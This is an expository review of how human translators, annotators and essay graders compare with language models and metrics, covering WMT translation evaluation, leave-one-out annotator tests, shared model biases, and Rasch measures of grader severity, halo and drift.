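The human translation had come sixth in the official ranking. In the new review it was about level with GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small specialised system, but still clearly worse than Gemini. About 4.2% of its words were in natural-sounding passages, compared with roughly 3.5% of Gemini's. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking, did best on this measure at 5.67%, but 9.6% of its words were in passages with errors, and many of the errors were wrong word endings. Only 10 of the English passages had a translation without any error. Of the 15 error-free translations, seven were by Gemini, five by Shy-hunyuan-MT and three by the human translators.

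This was one reviewer's judgement of one language pair, but it shows how two translations can earn similar scores for different reasons. An error count gives no credit for good phrasing, and a translation can lose the author's voice without containing any error that a reviewer would mark. That may be why fiction got the highest scores of any kind of text at WMT25.

Translation systems sometimes write in the wrong language, an error a professional translator is unlikely to make. When asked for Maasai, systems often wrote Swahili, and when asked for Egyptian Arabic, they tended to write standard Arabic. Automatic scoring can make this worse. Kanojia and colleagues had scoring programs choose the best of several machine translations for each of 3,277 documents, and about 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents meant to be translated into Kazakh, 54 had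 this problem, and nearly all of those were in Russian.

Human translators also commonly make other errors that people associate with machines. *REBEAL* finds added content in all nine sets of human translations it examined, and text copied from the source in seven of them.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) quote a WMT26 item that shows both kinds of error. The speaker says that a competitor, apparently a racehorse, was "travelling beautifully" and that "we'll never know" where he would have finished. Google Translate translated "travelling" with a Czech verb for going on a journey. The human translator wrote that he galloped, but turned "we'll never know" into "we never know". A human reviewer gave Google Translate 70, the translator 90 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100, while an automatic metric scored Google Translate highest. Zouhar's team asks what it means for a translation to be 90% correct.

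### The two new nurses

The Last Translation Benchmark replaces overall scores with specific rules. Contributors submit texts, images, recordings and videos that leading systems translate badly, and they write rules that describe the failure. The first version has 3,456 items in 109 languages. A language model checks each translation against the rules for that item, and the translation passes only if it satisfies all of them. Checking is much easier than translating because the rules tell the model what to look for.

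One item is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A translator working into Czech has to choose a gender for the nurses, and the word "men's" shows that they are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used "sestry", a feminine word that means both "nurses" and "sisters". The human translator used "zdravotníci", a masculine plural. The rule for this item forbids "sestra" and similar words, so all three systems scored 0% and the human translation scored 100%.

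The rule covers only gender. "Zdravotníci" means health workers in general, so the human translation gets the gender right but loses the exact profession.

A score of 100 to 0 on the benchmark follows largely from how its items were chosen. Suppose a translator and a system are equally good, and each mistranslates 100 of the same 1,000 sentences. If they share 40 of these errors, their error consistency (kappa) is 0.33. On a test built from the system's 100 failures, the system scores 0% and the translator 60%. A test built from the translator's failures would reverse the scores. Both tests measure how much the two sets of errors overlap, not who makes fewer errors.

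The benchmark's human score also doesn't show how often translators get such sentences wrong. Everyone who submits an item must supply a correct translation, and another contributor reviews the submission. Someone who has just written a sentence to cause a mistake is unlikely to make that mistake. Researchers would have to test translators who had never seen the rules.

Zouhar and colleagues say that the benchmark is meant to find weaknesses, not to estimate the quality of a typical translation. Choosing items that systems fail makes sense for finding weaknesses. The benchmark can also be used to compare later systems, although their scores will still come from sentences that were hard for earlier ones.

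WMT25 used a milder form of the same selection. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a program to predict which texts would be hard to translate and kept the hardest. Such texts are often hard for people too, so the effect on the ranking is uncertain. If the selection hurt systems more than translators, the systems' lead in many language pairs would have been larger on unselected texts.

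### What counts as an unbiased choice

The nurse sentence has a right answer because of the men's record. If the sentence were "The two new nurses start on Monday", the translator would still have to choose a gender but would have nothing to base the choice on. A single translation of that sentence can't show a bias, so researchers have to compare many such choices with some standard.

Suppose 90% of nurses in a country are women. A system uses the feminine for the nurses in 96 of 100 sentences like this one, and human translators do so in 98. The system's rate is 46 points above an even split and 6 points above the share in labour statistics, but 2 points below the translators' rate, so it is slightly less stereotyped than they are.

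An even split is the right standard for someone who thinks a translation shouldn't suggest who usually does a job. Labour statistics are more relevant if the concern is whether readers get an accurate picture of the profession. For an agency deciding whether to replace its translators with a system, the translators' rate matters most, because it shows whether the change would make the texts more or less stereotyped.

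Labour statistics are an imperfect standard for judging gender in translations, because matching them can lower accuracy. If 90% of nurses are women, a translator who makes every nurse female will be right 90% of the time. One who matches the statistics by choosing the feminine at random for 90% of nurses will be right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A translator who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore overshoot the statistics, and a system that has learned to predict the likeliest word may do the same. Whatever the reason, always choosing the feminine leaves no male nurses in the translations.

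There is little evidence on how human translators handle the same texts as translation systems. Research presented at WMT has mostly tested machines. Kocmi and colleagues report that, in the specialised tests of 2025, systems still had trouble with gender choice and agreement in some language pairs. The 2026 conference schedule, in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists a study of occupational gender bias in Turkish-to-English systems and another of gender bias in the metrics that score translations. The Last Translation Benchmark includes a human translation of the nurse sentence alongside the systems' versions, but one translation by someone who presumably knew the answer can't show how often professional translators make errors.

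A matched test could use the nurse sentence in three versions, one with the men's record, one with the women's record and one with no record. Several translators would have to translate each version, mixed with ordinary sentences so they didn't guess the purpose. Anyone who wrote "sestry" for both records would be ignoring the context, and the version without a record would give the missing human rate. The translators would also have to work from scratch. If they started from a machine translation, as WMT now encourages, some of the stereotyped choices in their work would be machine errors they had failed to correct.

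## Annotators and models scored against the same colleagues

In the translation studies, human reviewers judged each translation, and nobody scored the reviewers. Most work on labelling has the same gap. Researchers who want a model to mark rude comments, for example, usually ask several people to label a sample, treat the majority's label as correct, and report how often the model matches it. They don't score the annotators, because the annotators' labels set the standard. This makes a model's score of 80% hard to interpret, since the annotators would not match the majority every time either.

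Scoring both the annotators and the model against the annotators' majority would be unfair to the model, because each annotator's own vote counts towards that majority. If three annotators label each comment by tossing a coin, each will match the majority 75% of the time, while a model that also tosses a coin will match it 50% of the time.

### Leaving one person out

A leave-one-out comparison removes this advantage. Researchers set one annotator aside, score both that person and the model against the remaining annotators, and repeat the process for each annotator. In this example, three people and a model label six comments.

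| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cara | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rude | rude | rude | rude |
| 2 | rude | rude | fine | rude |
| 3 | fine | fine | fine | rude |
| 4 | fine | rude | fine | fine |
| 5 | fine | fine | rude | fine |
| 6 | rude | fine | rude | fine |

The model scores 67% under the usual method because it matches the majority on four of the six comments. The leave-one-out comparison sets aside one person at a time, then scores that person and the model on each comment by the share of the other two people who chose the same label. Ana, Ben and the model all call comment 2 rude, so when Cara is set aside, Cara scores 0 on that comment and the model scores 1.

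| Set aside | Person's average | Model's average | Model higher | Person higher | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cara | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The model scores lower than Ana, the same as Ben and higher than Cara. With three annotators and two labels, it can score higher than an annotator only on items where that annotator disagrees with the other two, and lower only on items where all three annotators chose the other label.

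### The alternative annotator test

Six comments are far too few to decide whether the model could replace an annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the comparison into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, and they recommend using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

For each annotator, the test computes f, the share of items on which the model agrees with the other annotators at least as well as this person does, and h, the share on which the person agrees with them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both. For Cara, f is 5/6 and h is 4/6. For numerical labels, the test compares distances from the other annotators' scores, and for free text it compares similarity to their responses.

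A model costs much less than a person, so the test lets it fall slightly short. The model wins against an annotator if the data reject the hypothesis that

f ≤ h − ε

where ε is the allowance for cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is h − f, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and n is the number of items. A large negative t is evidence for the model.

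Suppose the model does better on 15 items out of 100, the annotator does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then f is 0.80 and h is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.1, t is about −0.8 and the p-value is about 0.20, so the model doesn't win. With an allowance of 0.2, t is about −2.5, the p-value is below 0.01, and the model wins.

Each annotator adds another test, and so another chance for the model to win by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a standard correction, keeps the expected share of these false wins among all wins at 5% or less. The winning rate is the share of annotators the model beats after this correction, and the model passes if the rate is at least 0.5. Counting wins, rather than comparing the model with the annotators' average, keeps one weak annotator from deciding the result. For example, if three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam and a model scores 70, the model beats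 their average of 60 but only one of the three people.

A pass means the model is good enough for its price. In the example with 100 items, the model scored 5 points below the annotator and still won with the larger allowance. The result also depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05.

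Their main experiment tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. When the prompt also included four labelled examples, two models passed on a ninth, in which experts rated summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations.

How often a model matched the annotators' majority answer was a poor guide to whether it passed. GPT-4o failed on MT-Bench despite matching the majority on 68% of items, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed a word-association task with a match rate of only 39%, because that task had 16 categories and the crowd workers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. MT-Bench was also a weak test because it had about two annotators per item, so setting one aside usually left only one other for comparison.

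Results also varied within datasets. On pictures of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour features but had trouble with shape features, such as an irregular border. Calderon and colleagues also point out a flaw in their test. For one aspect of the summaries, 89% of the majority scores were 5, so a model that always answered 5 would pass on ties alone. They suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores.

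The test needs about 30 items from each annotator, but crowd workers often label only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and measure how much inter-annotator agreement changes. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth, with allowance for sampling error.

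They applied this test to 18 models and 20 datasets, and models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). The pass rate rises to 47% if each model uses its best prompt for each dataset, though picking the prompt after seeing the results can inflate the rate. Newer models still fail often, but the two tests and their datasets differ too much to measure progress between them.

One dataset, of photographs of ordinary objects, also came with correct labels. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So agreement was a good substitute for accuracy on this dataset, where people rarely make mistakes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

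### Human reviewers as contestants

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) applied the same idea to metrics, the programs that score translations. Researchers judge a metric by how closely it matches human reviewers, but had rarely measured how closely one set of reviewers matches another. Proietti and colleagues used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which professionals had scored the same translations more than once. They took one set of scores from the detailed MQM protocol as the standard and evaluated both the other reviewers and the metrics against it.

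Several reviewers shared the work on each test set, so the same person could have supplied both the reference judgements and the human judgements scored against them. To prevent this, the team kept only passages where the two came from different people, which left between 145 and 1,065 passages per test set.

The contestants had to put whole translation systems, and different translations of the same passage, in the same order as the standard. The table gives the best rank of any human contestant and of the leading metrics. Contestants share a rank when the data can't reliably separate them.

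| Test set | Systems: people | Systems: metrics | Passages: people | Passages: metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2022 English–German | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 English–German | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

From 2022 on, the best metrics matched or beat the best reviewers in nearly every comparison. The reviewers' results also depended on their protocol. Those who used MQM, the protocol also used to set the standard, shared first place for ranking systems in all six test sets where they took part. In 2024 the only human contestants used ESA, a simpler protocol, and two metrics beat them. Reviewers who gave only an overall score often did much worse, and came 22nd at ranking passages in the 2023 Chinese–English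 test.

Proietti and colleagues do not claim that metrics have reached parity with human evaluators. The measure used for single passages favours evaluators that give finely graded scores, as metrics do, while people tend to use a limited set of values. Some of the human evaluators may also have worked carelessly or from unclear guidelines. In the 2023 English–German test, most of them were level with BLEU, an old metric that only counts matching words and phrases, but that test set had only 145 passages.

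The translations may also have been too easy to judge. A metric that measures only fluency ranked systems as well as the ESA reviewers did, and ranked passages better. Other research has found that metrics can be less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text and can miss errors of number, gender or word meaning. Finally, a metric can rank highly because it reproduces the judgements of the reviewers who set the standard. Proietti and colleagues mention one that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had optimised it to match the individual raters.

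This last objection applies to every leave-one-out comparison, because a metric can agree with a reviewer's colleagues without judging translations well. If the colleagues all overlook the same kind of error, a metric that also fails to detect it will score higher than a reviewer who notices it.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, substituted four language models for human reviewers on data from WMT25, and the results were less favourable to the models. Across 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four, agreed with reviewers significantly better than reviewers agreed with each other in eight, and significantly worse in 20. Unlike Proietti's team, who compared only rankings, Almaghout and colleagues compared the scores themselves, so a model that ranked translations perfectly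 but scored them all too generously would still show lower agreement.

### A second look at the same errors

Reviewers differ partly because they overlook errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google gave professional translators news translations with errors already marked and asked them to correct the marks. The reviewers didn't know whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's. The table shows what they did, as a percentage of the original marks. The ranges cover Chinese–English and English–German.

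| Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same reviewer | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| A colleague | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

Reviewers kept most of their own marks but found many errors they had missed the first time. They added the most to the automatic systems' marks, because people had marked 2.7 times as many errors as those systems in the first round.

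Riley and colleagues planted false errors to see whether reviewers would trust whatever was already on the screen. Reviewers deleted 82% of them in Chinese–English and 71% in English–German. Most reviewers rarely kept a false error unchanged, but one reviewer kept 79% of them unchanged.

The second look also increased agreement between separate groups of reviewers. The overlap between their marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.31 to 0.37 in Chinese–English and from about 0.34 to 0.39 in English–German. The groups had no members in common and didn't see each other's marks, so copying can't explain the increase. Reviewers also generally came closer to the corrected human marks when they corrected an automatic system's marks than when they started from scratch, and they took 2% to 12% less time.

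A reviewer working alone in a single pass is therefore a weaker human baseline than one whose work gets a second look. Most of the people that metrics beat in Proietti's rankings had worked without that second look. Even after correction, the groups marked largely different stretches of text, so oversights explain only part of their disagreement.

### Errors that models have in common

Replacing a whole team of annotators with models carries a risk that replacing one annotator doesn't, because the models may all err in the same direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary from item to item, from systematic errors, which shift labels in a consistent direction. Both kinds of error can produce the same agreement score.

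Suppose researchers want to know whether people write more rational replies to satirical videos than to other news videos. Human coders label 1,000 replies to each kind of video, and two models label the same replies.

| | Satire replies labelled rational | Other replies labelled rational | Agreement with coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 200 | 200 | – |
| Model A | 200 | 200 | 90% |
| Model B | 300 | 100 | 90% |

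In each group, model A misses 50 rational replies and wrongly labels 50 others as rational. Model B wrongly labels 100 replies as rational in the satire group and misses 100 rational replies in the other. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's "rational" labels that are correct with the share of rational replies it finds, are also identical. Yet a researcher using model B would conclude that satire attracts three times as many rational replies.

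Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, found a less extreme version of this in real data. They had four models label 2,459 YouTube replies with five prompts each, making 20 artificial annotators. Most agreed with the human coders on about 85% of the replies. The coders' labels showed no significant link between satire and rationality, but the labels from all 20 artificial annotators showed a positive link, and for most of them it differed significantly from the coders' result.

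To find out whether the errors were random, the team compared the 20 annotators with simulated ones. All 20 matched the coders on about 20% of the replies, and at least 15 matched them on about 80%. In the first simulation, 20 annotators each started from the coders' labels and flipped 15% of them at random. All 20 would match the coders on only about 4% of replies (0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times), and at least 15 would match them on about 93%. The real annotators all agreed with the coders more often than the simulated ones, but it was also more common for six or more of them to disagree with the coders (about 20% of replies, compared with 7%).

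Some replies may just have been easy, so in the second simulation the simulated annotators made no errors on the 20% of replies where all the real ones had matched the coders. This reproduced the unanimous cases but still gave too few replies on which many annotators disagreed with the coders. The other two simulations started from the label that most of the artificial annotators had chosen and added random errors. When errors were allowed on every reply, unanimous agreement with the coders almost disappeared. The simulation that added no errors to the easy replies fitted the data best. Stolwijk and colleagues conclude that, outside the easy cases, the models agree more with one another than with people, which suggests a systematic bias.

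The evidence is weaker than 20 annotators would suggest. There were only four models, and four of the five prompts came from the same codebook, so part of the agreement is between annotators that use the same model. Coders' mistakes could also look like shared bias, because good annotators would all disagree with a coder who had made an error.

Stolwijk and colleagues reject that explanation because, for rationality, the annotators with higher F1 scores had more distorted results. But the coders found a link close to zero, as would an annotator whose labels are mostly noise. One small model agreed with the coders on only 45% of replies, yet its result was among the few that did not differ significantly from theirs. Because a bad annotator can seem unbiased in this way, the relationship with F1 doesn't rule out mistakes by the coders. Across all five concepts in the study, F1 scores and distortion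 had no significant relationship. Either way, choosing the model with the best F1 score did not protect the study's conclusion.

Almaghout and colleagues report a clearer example of a shared error. About 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations in the WMT25 data seem to have been in standard Arabic instead. The human reviewers gave these translations zero, as instructed, but all four language models gave them high scores despite having the same instruction. People agreed with each other almost perfectly (above 0.90, where 1 is complete agreement), while the models' agreement with people was below zero. A panel of only these models would probably have missed the error, but including even one human reviewer makes the conflict obvious.

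Models don't always make the same mistakes. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared how seven models identified features such as synchronised dancing in descriptions of rituals. The average kappa between two models was 0.23, compared with 0.57 between the two human coders. The coders also had biases, and one generally found more instances than the other. Researchers therefore have to check for shared bias among models on each task.

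### When people disagree

How much these comparisons can show depends on why the people disagreed. Some disagreement is noise from oversights, and annotators can correct some of these with a second look. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that much of the remaining disagreement comes from unclear texts and instructions, which cause disagreement among both people and models.

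The three coders labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and 13 models did the same with identical codebooks. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61 (on a scale where 0 is chance), and the agreement of all the models except the oldest with the coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the coders' average agreement was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The models matched the third coder 81% to 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, and about 65% of the time when the other two disagreed.

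For one of the studies, they then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached a similar level. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Much of the earlier disagreement had therefore come from the codebook, so it would have been wrong to count every difference from a human label as a model's mistake.

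"Observational equivalence" is still too strong a description. Nakamura and colleagues compared how often people and models agree, but a model can have a high rate of agreement even when its errors all go in the same direction, as model B does in the satire example. Their coders also had no training or practice on the tasks, so experienced coders might have agreed with each other more.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range when texts remain ambiguous. If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly fit a category and another 100 could reasonably be labelled either way, the share that fits is between 30% and 40%. Reporting a range is more honest than forcing a label onto each text, but the range becomes too wide to be useful if many texts are ambiguous.

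Other disagreements reflect real differences of view. People may understand a remark and the instructions and still disagree about whether the remark is offensive. Calderon and colleagues note that when only one annotator flags hate speech, that person often belongs to an underrepresented group. Yet they prove that, when the labels are categories, the best possible annotator by the standard version of their test always gives the majority's answer. If eight annotators in ten never find a certain kind of joke offensive and the other two always do, a model that always sides with the eight will pass easily. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to minority labels or to particular annotators when such views matter.

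Omar and colleagues tested models on a set of chatbot conversations that people had labelled for safety. Four models passed when the human labels came from the whole pool of annotators. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, which the whole-pool test had not shown. A failure may mean only that a group had too few labels to show that the model was good enough, so it isn't proof of bias against the group.

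Omar and colleagues also propose a stricter version for studies of the differences between annotators. It fails a model that makes the labels noticeably more uniform, as well as one that makes them less uniform. In the main experiment, 49 of the 71 passes came from models that had raised agreement. They take this as a sign that the model may be a better choice than another annotator from the same pool, which is reasonable if the annotators were making mistakes. But if the annotators held different views, the higher agreement means that some of those views have been lost from the data.

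## Essay graders and grading models measured with the same tools

Two graders can agree on which essays are best even if one scores every essay lower. The correlation between their scores, a common check on grading models, doesn't reveal this gap. Exam boards have long measured such gaps between human graders, because a student's result shouldn't depend on who marked the essay. Researchers now apply the same methods to models.

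### How exam boards measure their graders

Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same work. Halo is the effect of an overall impression on separate sub-scores, as when a grader who enjoys a story also scores its spelling generously. Repeatability is self-consistency in scoring, measured by how closely a grader's second score for an essay matches the first. Drift is a change in a grader's scoring over time, for example through practice or fatigue. It is hard to detect. In simulations by Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (*Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*), there was more than a 50% chance of detecting practice or fatigue only when the effects were very large.

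The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) gives an example from a German exam, in which 18 trained raters scored essays by 307 people on four levels, numbered 2 to 5. Raters 13 and 03 graded the same 21 essays. Their scores correlated at 0.66, so they largely agreed about which essays were better, but they gave an essay the same level only 24% of the time, and Rater 03 never gave a lower level than Rater 13. Raters 13 and 16 gave the same level 60% of the time, but they were the two strictest of the 18, so their agreement doesn't show that either was accurate.

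A grader's average score doesn't measure severity either, because graders get different essays. Raters 10 and 14 gave almost the same average level, 3.48 and 3.45, but Rater 10 had weaker essays and was much more lenient. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, separates the two effects:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = writer ability − task difficulty − grader severity − step difficulty

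P_k is the probability that the essay gets score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. Step difficulty is how hard it is to get from the lower score to the higher one. All four quantities are in logits.

Suppose a writer has an ability of 1.0, the task has a difficulty of 0.2, and the step from a score of 3 to a score of 4 has a difficulty of 0.3. With these values fixed, the chance of a 4 rather than a 3 depends on the grader.

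| Grader | Severity | Log-odds of 4 over 3 | Odds | Chance of a 4, if the score is 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1.5 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 88% |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Strict | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 27% |

Nobody knows these values in advance, so a program finds the ones that best fit all the scores. This works as long as the graders have enough essays in common to link them. The program can then estimate the score a grader of average severity would have given each writer.

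The 18 German graders had extensive training, yet their severities spread over 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread in the writers' abilities. After adjustment for the essays each grader received, the average levels they awarded ranged from 3.00 to 4.23, a gap of 41% of the scale.

### Twelve models as graders

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that testing standards treat an automated grader as one more grader and require its developer to demonstrate its agreement, severity and fairness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) assessed these properties in 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, setting out the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The models scored 977 Portuguese essays and 1,400 English essays three times each. One model became unavailable before the English round, which left 11. The model calls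 cost about $460 in total.

Students wrote the Portuguese essays as practice for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam whose five sub-scores add up to a total between 0 and 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The 219-point gap between the two models is about 44 points per sub-score, more than one 40-point scoring step. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 models fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change a correlation, so a school that chose a model by its correlation could not tell a lenient model from a strict one.

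The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their graders, so it is unclear how strict those graders were. This doesn't affect the 219-point difference, which is between two models.

Two trained graders had scored each English essay. On each of the four sets of essays, the two graders' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the highest and lowest of the 11 models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Every model was stricter than the human graders on every set. Because 11 averages will usually span a wider range than two, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times that of the human graders.

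The 1% figure probably understates how much trained graders usually differ. If several people took turns as "rater 1", their differences in severity would have averaged out. The 18 graders of the German exam covered 41% of their scale, more than the models did on any of the English sets. The two exams differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but trained graders can differ as widely as the models did.

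How strictly the models graded also depended on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide, the models kept nearly the same order from lenient to strict in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56).

Severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people underrated, and any independent grader will tend to score those higher. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first grader's score and compared the models with the second grader. The models still compressed their scores towards the middle on two of the four sets, but not on the third. The pattern reversed on the fourth, which contained long narratives.

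Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, also found scores squeezed towards the middle when GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models marked assignments with a human mark below 50 about 12 points higher than the human marker did, and those with a human mark of 70 or more about 12 points lower. Each assignment had only one human mark, so the artefact inflates these gaps as well. But the models' marks had only 46% to 83% of the spread of the human marks, and noise in the human marks alone would not easily explain the lower figures. Strong students would lose marks, and weak writers would not learn how weak their work was.

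### Repeated calls and new versions

Noise in a grader's scores is usually reduced by repeating the question and averaging the results. In Sunkavalli's data, a model's score for a Portuguese essay typically differed from the model's long-run average for that essay by about 43 points. Averaging three scores reduces this difference to about 25 points. Sonnet 4.6's scores would still be 189 points too low, however many were averaged. One or two calls were enough to make any model's scores highly repeatable, and much of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting.

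The average of repeated scores was stable but not especially accurate. On three of the four English sets, two trained graders' scores were closer to each other than the best model's scores were to human scores. The models tested by Corsi and colleagues also gave nearly identical marks when they regraded an assignment, but their rank correlations with human marks were only 0.34 to 0.67. Published correlations between two human markers in the same subject range from 0.47 to 0.93. Averaging the three models' marks was no better than using the best model alone, because the models tended to make the same errors.

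Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays and found that moving to a newer version changed the scores far more than repeating the grading with the same model did.

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

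If a school system switched from grading with Sonnet 4.5 to grading with Sonnet 4.6 between two exams, its students would score 133 points lower even if their writing had not changed. All the models ran on one company's servers, so part of a shift in scores could come from the surrounding software rather than the model.

When exam boards talk about drift in people, they mean changes in the same grader, such as one who gets tired, whereas a new version of a model is closer to a replacement with almost the same name. Han and Zheng (2026) looked for the human kind of drift in a GPT-based grader that scored the same 97 assignments as four people, and found only mild changes over time.

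Sunkavalli predicted that a new version would change severity but leave agreement with people about the same, making the change hard to notice. But agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons. Checking severity directly works better. If a school has both versions score the same 20 essays, it will usually detect any of the four larger shifts, though it would need about 100 essays to detect the 19-point one.

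### A halo result that reversed

To measure halo, Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict each sub-score from the writer's ability, the grader's severity and the difficulty of that sub-score. Sunkavalli then subtracted each prediction from the actual sub-score. If an essay's differences tend to be all high or all low, an overall impression may have influenced its sub-scores. The halo figure is the average correlation between these differences.

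The planned comparison was between the models' sub-scores on the Portuguese essays and trained graders' sub-scores on two of the English sets. The models' average was 0.26, and the pooled human average was 0.15. The rule fixed in advance required the models' average to exceed the human average by more than 0.10, and it passed that threshold by only 0.016. But the models and the human graders had graded different essays, in different languages, with different sub-scores.

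An independent reviewer pointed out this weakness, and Sunkavalli then had 11 models score the English essays on the same sub-scores as the people.

| Comparison | Models | Trained graders |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: Portuguese essays for models, English for people | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Follow-up: same essays, English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Follow-up: same essays, English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

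In the follow-up, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human graders, so there is no credible evidence that models show more halo than people. The follow-up doesn't establish that people show more halo either, because the same graders' figures on set 7 rose from almost nothing to 0.36 and 0.47 only because the analysis now included the models. A likely reason is that each writer's estimated ability came from the scores of 11 models and two people, so it mostly reflected the models' scores. When a person rated an essay higher than the models did, all of that person's sub-scores would be above the prediction, which looks like halo.

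Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that the follow-up might never have happened if the first comparison had gone the other way. One practical remedy is to have a model assign each sub-score in a separate call, so that it cannot see its other scores. When six of the cheaper models were run this way, the typical halo figure fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Trained graders and untrained models

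The people who scored the English essays had trained to a common standard, while the models had only a scoring guide in the prompt and could not reason in writing before they answered. A grader can be able to judge writing without knowing how strictly a particular exam applies its scale, so a lack of that knowledge is an auxiliary factor, like the missing example sentences in the grammar tests.

Calibration is one way to estimate how much this matters. Sunkavalli measured the average gap between each model's scores and human scores on 100 essays, then corrected the model's other scores by that amount. The worst case was Nova Lite, which scored the Portuguese essays 148 points too low. With a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction and 10% after it. The share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so wrong decisions overall fell from 57% to 26%.

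Most of the wrongly failed essays had therefore come from a misplaced standard, which shifting every score by the same amount could correct. The shift can't change how a model ranks the essays, so the model's correlation with human scores stays the same. Calibrating on 100 essays reduced the typical error across all the models from 191 points to 160, and calibrating on only 10 reduced it to 167. Some of the remaining error is noise in the human scores, but Sunkavalli concludes that even after calibration, none of these models should make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

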